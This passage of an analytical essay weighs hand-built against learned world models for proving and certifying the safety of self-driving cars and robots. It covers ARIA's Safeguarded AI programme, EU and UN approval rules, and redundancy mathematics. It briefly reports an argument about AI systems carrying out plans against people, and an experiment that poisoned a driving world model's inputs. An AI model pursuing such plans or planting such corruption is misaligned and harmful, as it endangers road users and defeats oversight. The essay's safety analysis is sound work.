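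Pedestrians are harder to account for. A sound model could treat everyone as able to run in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, which would have covered the woman in Tempe however the software classified her. But a car that travels at 14 metres per second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 14 metres to stop. Without braking, it covers that distance in one second, in which a pedestrian can run 3 metres. The car would therefore have to slow down for anyone within about 3 metres of its path, which on many city streets is nearly everyone on the pavement. Driving at a normal speed requires assuming that most people will stay where they are, which is sometimes false.

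One commenter on Ammann's essay, who had attended the workshop where the 2024 paper began, called it "risible" to claim that such models can be both sound and useful. The commenter has a point about city traffic, but the criticism is too sweeping for a robot arm in a cage, where a few limits on speed and reach may be enough.

Ammann's other defence is a run-time monitor like ModelPlex, with a simpler backup controller. In one design, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still rescue the system over the next few steps. The commenter replied that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This seems unfair, because the guarantee holds only if the system behaves as the model predicts, and the monitor checks whether it does. The bigger weakness is that engineers use the same model to calculate what the backup can rescue, so the ice that makes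 the main controller fail can make the backup fail too.

Ammann's best practical example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which trained in a simulator fitted to data. The bat's soft rubber was the hardest part to model. The engineers represented it with three extra springs, and the robot beat most people. Ammann acknowledges that nobody has proved how large the error from those springs can be. This hardly matters in table tennis, where the worst result of an error is usually a lost point.

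Dalrymple and colleagues have a more ambitious reply to the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system can carry out an elaborate plan against people only if it can predict the plan's results, so if such a system is possible, an adequate world model should be too. This may hold for deliberate takeovers, but it doesn't hold for accidents. Accidents don't require good predictions, and Uber's car in Tempe was dangerous partly because its predictions were so bad.

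They also point out that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that an explicit model at least exposes them. This is their most convincing argument, and it favours hand-built models and readable machine-written ones over neural networks, although exposing the assumptions doesn't show that they are true.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the modelling problem by asking a narrower question. Another of the 2024 paper's co-authors explains in a comment on Ammann's essay that a DNA-synthesis machine can refuse any sequence that a safety board hasn't approved, so it doesn't have to predict which ones harm people. Waymo did something similar when it took its cars off freeways instead of relying on a model of closed lanes.

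### The British programme in 2026

The main public test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. It originally aimed to show that AI could control physical systems, such as parts of an energy grid, under mathematical guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains why he cancelled a planned competition to develop specialised AI for this purpose. General AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway.

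The programme moved the £18 million set aside for that work to general tools for modelling and proof. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it also dropped a second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, but let existing projects finish. Ammann, who now directs the programme, describes the new plan in her May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. She thinks a timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind verified "gatekeepers" is less likely than before. She still hopes to reach power grids, transport and medical devices later, but the programme ends in late 2027.

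The reasons given concern the speed of AI progress, so the change is not evidence that modelling the physical world failed. But the hardest part of the proposal will be tested less, because a computer program is already an exact set of rules, and a proof about it needs far fewer assumptions about things like friction or pedestrians.

### What approval rules ask of a simulation

Vehicle regulators want to know whether a manufacturer's simulation results are good enough to count as evidence, which is a more modest aim than proof. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles that drive in a predefined area, travel a fixed route between two hubs, or park themselves. Manufacturers must document that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, and the regulation gives criteria for judging results from "virtual toolchains", meaning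 simulators and the software used with them.

This credibility assessment covers what the simulation can do, how closely it reproduces measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what skills its users need, and whether it suits its purpose. None of the 35 terms that the regulation originally defined distinguishes a hand-built toolchain from a learned one.

An assessor can test accuracy the same way for both kinds of model, by comparing simulated drives with real ones. Soundness is harder to judge in a learned model, because the assessor can examine its training data and loss but can't read its rules. The manufacturer would also have to demonstrate the model's accuracy again after each retraining.

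In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the secretary of the responsible working party expects the rules to take effect in January 2027. The forum passed the same rules under two agreements. Countries in the older agreement accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted under the newer one, which leaves more decisions to each country. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a member of the newer agreement can decline to adopt such rules if it gives its reasons in writing.

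*Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page from the vehicle regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, says the UN rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, a *safety case* (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring on the road. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* adds that the draft required manufacturers to show that their simulations, track tests and road tests were credible.

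GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposal from the month of the vote that would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. This is close to asking for a list of known omissions. For a hand-built simulator, engineers can write the list from the rules, noting for example that vehicles don't crumple or that traffic can't react. For a learned model, they can list what the recordings lack, but the list may be incomplete because the model can also get events wrong when the recordings include events of that kind.

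ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken. Uber's software in Tempe is an example, since many of its errors followed from its design. The standard classifies scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Under the standard, developers should make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and search for unknown ones until they have good reason to believe few remain.

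Both kinds of model can help with that search. A hand-built simulator can reveal a dangerous combination of things its engineers included, such as a certain speed, a bend and a pedestrian who appears late, but it can't produce a towed pickup if nobody programmed one. A video model can produce scenes that no engineer listed, but it may show them ending safely, as Vista did when it made a crossing van vanish. Running either model for longer doesn't by itself show that few unknown hazards remain.

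UN groups are still working on how these rules should treat AI. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a working group on AI in vehicles plans to submit a reference document in June 2027. The agenda for the next phase of the automated-driving rules includes "end-to-end systems", in which one network does most of the driving. Both mainly concern AI inside the car. A learned simulator that helps to approve the car is a separate issue, because the car's own software might be entirely conventional.

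Regulators are also discussing virtual tests for other vehicle rules. At a workshop in May 2026, most participants wanted to build on the automated-driving text. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* lists what they had yet to agree on, including safety margins, levels of credibility and the skills auditors need.

The US Defense Department's manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems has a similar gap. It requires tests of the finished system under attack, but it doesn't address whether the simulated world the system trained in was trustworthy (Tran, 2026, *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*).

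### Using each kind to check the other

If hand-built and learned models make different mistakes, engineers could run both and treat an action as safe only when both predict that it is. How much this helps depends on how often the models miss the same hazards:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid A \text{ misses}).$$

Suppose models A and B each miss 10% of hazards. If their misses are independent, B misses 10% of the hazards that A misses, so together they miss 1% of all hazards. Dalrymple and colleagues use this calculation for redundant parts, such as a car's camera and lidar, and state that it requires independence. If B misses 40% of what A misses, together they miss 4%. If they miss exactly the same hazards, together they still miss 10%, so adding the second model doesn't catch any more hazards.

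Two models can miss the same hazards even if their teams share nothing, because some hazards are hard for everyone. Suppose one hazard in ten is unusual, and each model misses 55% of the unusual hazards and 5% of the rest. Each model then misses 10% overall. Even if the misses are independent within each group, both models miss 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05², or 3.25%, of all hazards. That is more than three times the 1% expected if the misses were fully independent, and about nine tenths of the hazards both models miss are unusual.

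Learned and hand-built world models are more likely to leave out the same things when they share data, tests or sensors. If engineers fit a simulator's traffic to the same driving logs that train a video model, neither will contain many drivers who fail to brake, because the logs contain few. If the teams building them test against the same list of scenarios, both will fix the problems on that list and leave the rest. A network trained partly on a simulator's output, as ReSim was, can copy the simulator's omissions, and the agreement between the two can then look like confirmation. If both models rely on camera data, both will lack direct measurements of an object's weight or a road's grip.

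Comparing the models with each other won't reveal the hazards that both miss. Ecologists estimate how many fish a lake holds by catching fish twice and counting how many turn up both times, and engineers could try the same with hazards. In the example with unusual hazards, suppose there are 10,000 hazards and each model finds 9,000, including 8,325 that both find. The ecologists' formula gives a total of 9,000 × 9,000 / 8,325, or about 9,730. The models have found 9,675 between them, so the formula implies that about 55 remain, when the true number is 325. The estimate is too low because the formula assumes that the models miss hazards independently, and the engineers are worried about the case where they tend to miss the same ones.

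Engineers could measure this directly by running both kinds of model on the same real accidents and counting how many both miss. To be 95% confident that both kinds miss the same accident less than 1% of the time, they would need about 300 accidents without a single joint miss. The accidents would also have to be new to both teams. The comparison of bouncing and colliding cubes gives some hope that the two kinds miss different things, but it measured average errors in a simulated world, not missed hazards on a road.

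Two models also produce more false alarms than one. If each wrongly rejects 5% of safe manoeuvres and their errors are independent, together they reject nearly 10%. False alarms can lead engineers to weaken the check, as when Uber suppressed emergency braking for one second to avoid them.

Disagreement between a learned and a hand-built simulator is more useful than agreement, as it is between two hand-built ones, because engineers can see which case to try on a test track. They can make these disagreements more informative by keeping the training data separate and having different people draw up the scenarios. They should also withhold data on some real accidents from both teams and use it only in the final comparison.

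### Which model for which job?

Hand-built models have a better record than learned ones when engineers can state the hazard and measure the quantities that matter. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash broadly agreed with the later track test. Real robots now walk using policies trained in physics engines, often with learned corrections for the motors. Hand-built models also suit proofs and the run-time checks derived from them.

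Someone who prefers learned models could argue that this record makes simulators look better than they are, because engineers choose tasks that simulators handle well. The failure of the snap-together robots on the real course supports this view, since their simulator was perfectly readable. A hand-built model deserves trust mainly under conditions where someone has compared it with reality.

The evidence better supports using learned models than hand-built ones to rank robot policies across many real rooms and to predict how a policy reacts to unfamiliar-looking scenes. Learned models are also useful for producing test images of rare events. Tran reports that the self-driving company Wayve uses its model to generate emergency braking and sudden cut-ins for training and testing. A network can also predict motion better than a physics engine when recordings cover the conditions well.

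Supporters expect these models to keep improving with scale, and Wayve found that its model improved predictably with more data and computing power. But Tran cites a study of video generators that found almost no relation between how realistic the videos looked and how well they obeyed physics. More realistic videos could therefore make the remaining errors harder to notice.

Learned models also give attackers a way to create omissions. In an experiment Tran describes, researchers altered the spatial data fed to a driving world model so that vehicles appeared or disappeared in videos that still looked normal. Evaluators judged up to 55% of these attacks successful. Planning performance fell by roughly 20% when the researchers trained on the corrupted videos. Someone with access to a hand-built simulator could sabotage it too, but a reviewer can compare its rules line by line with an earlier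 version.

The evidence for either kind of model is too weak to estimate how often a car will cause a rare, serious crash. Tran expects regulators of world models to rely more on monitoring, recalls and liability after release, and the UN rules already require monitoring on the road. These measures work tolerably well when an omission first causes harmless incidents, as Waymo's did in closed lanes, but poorly when its first visible effect is a death.
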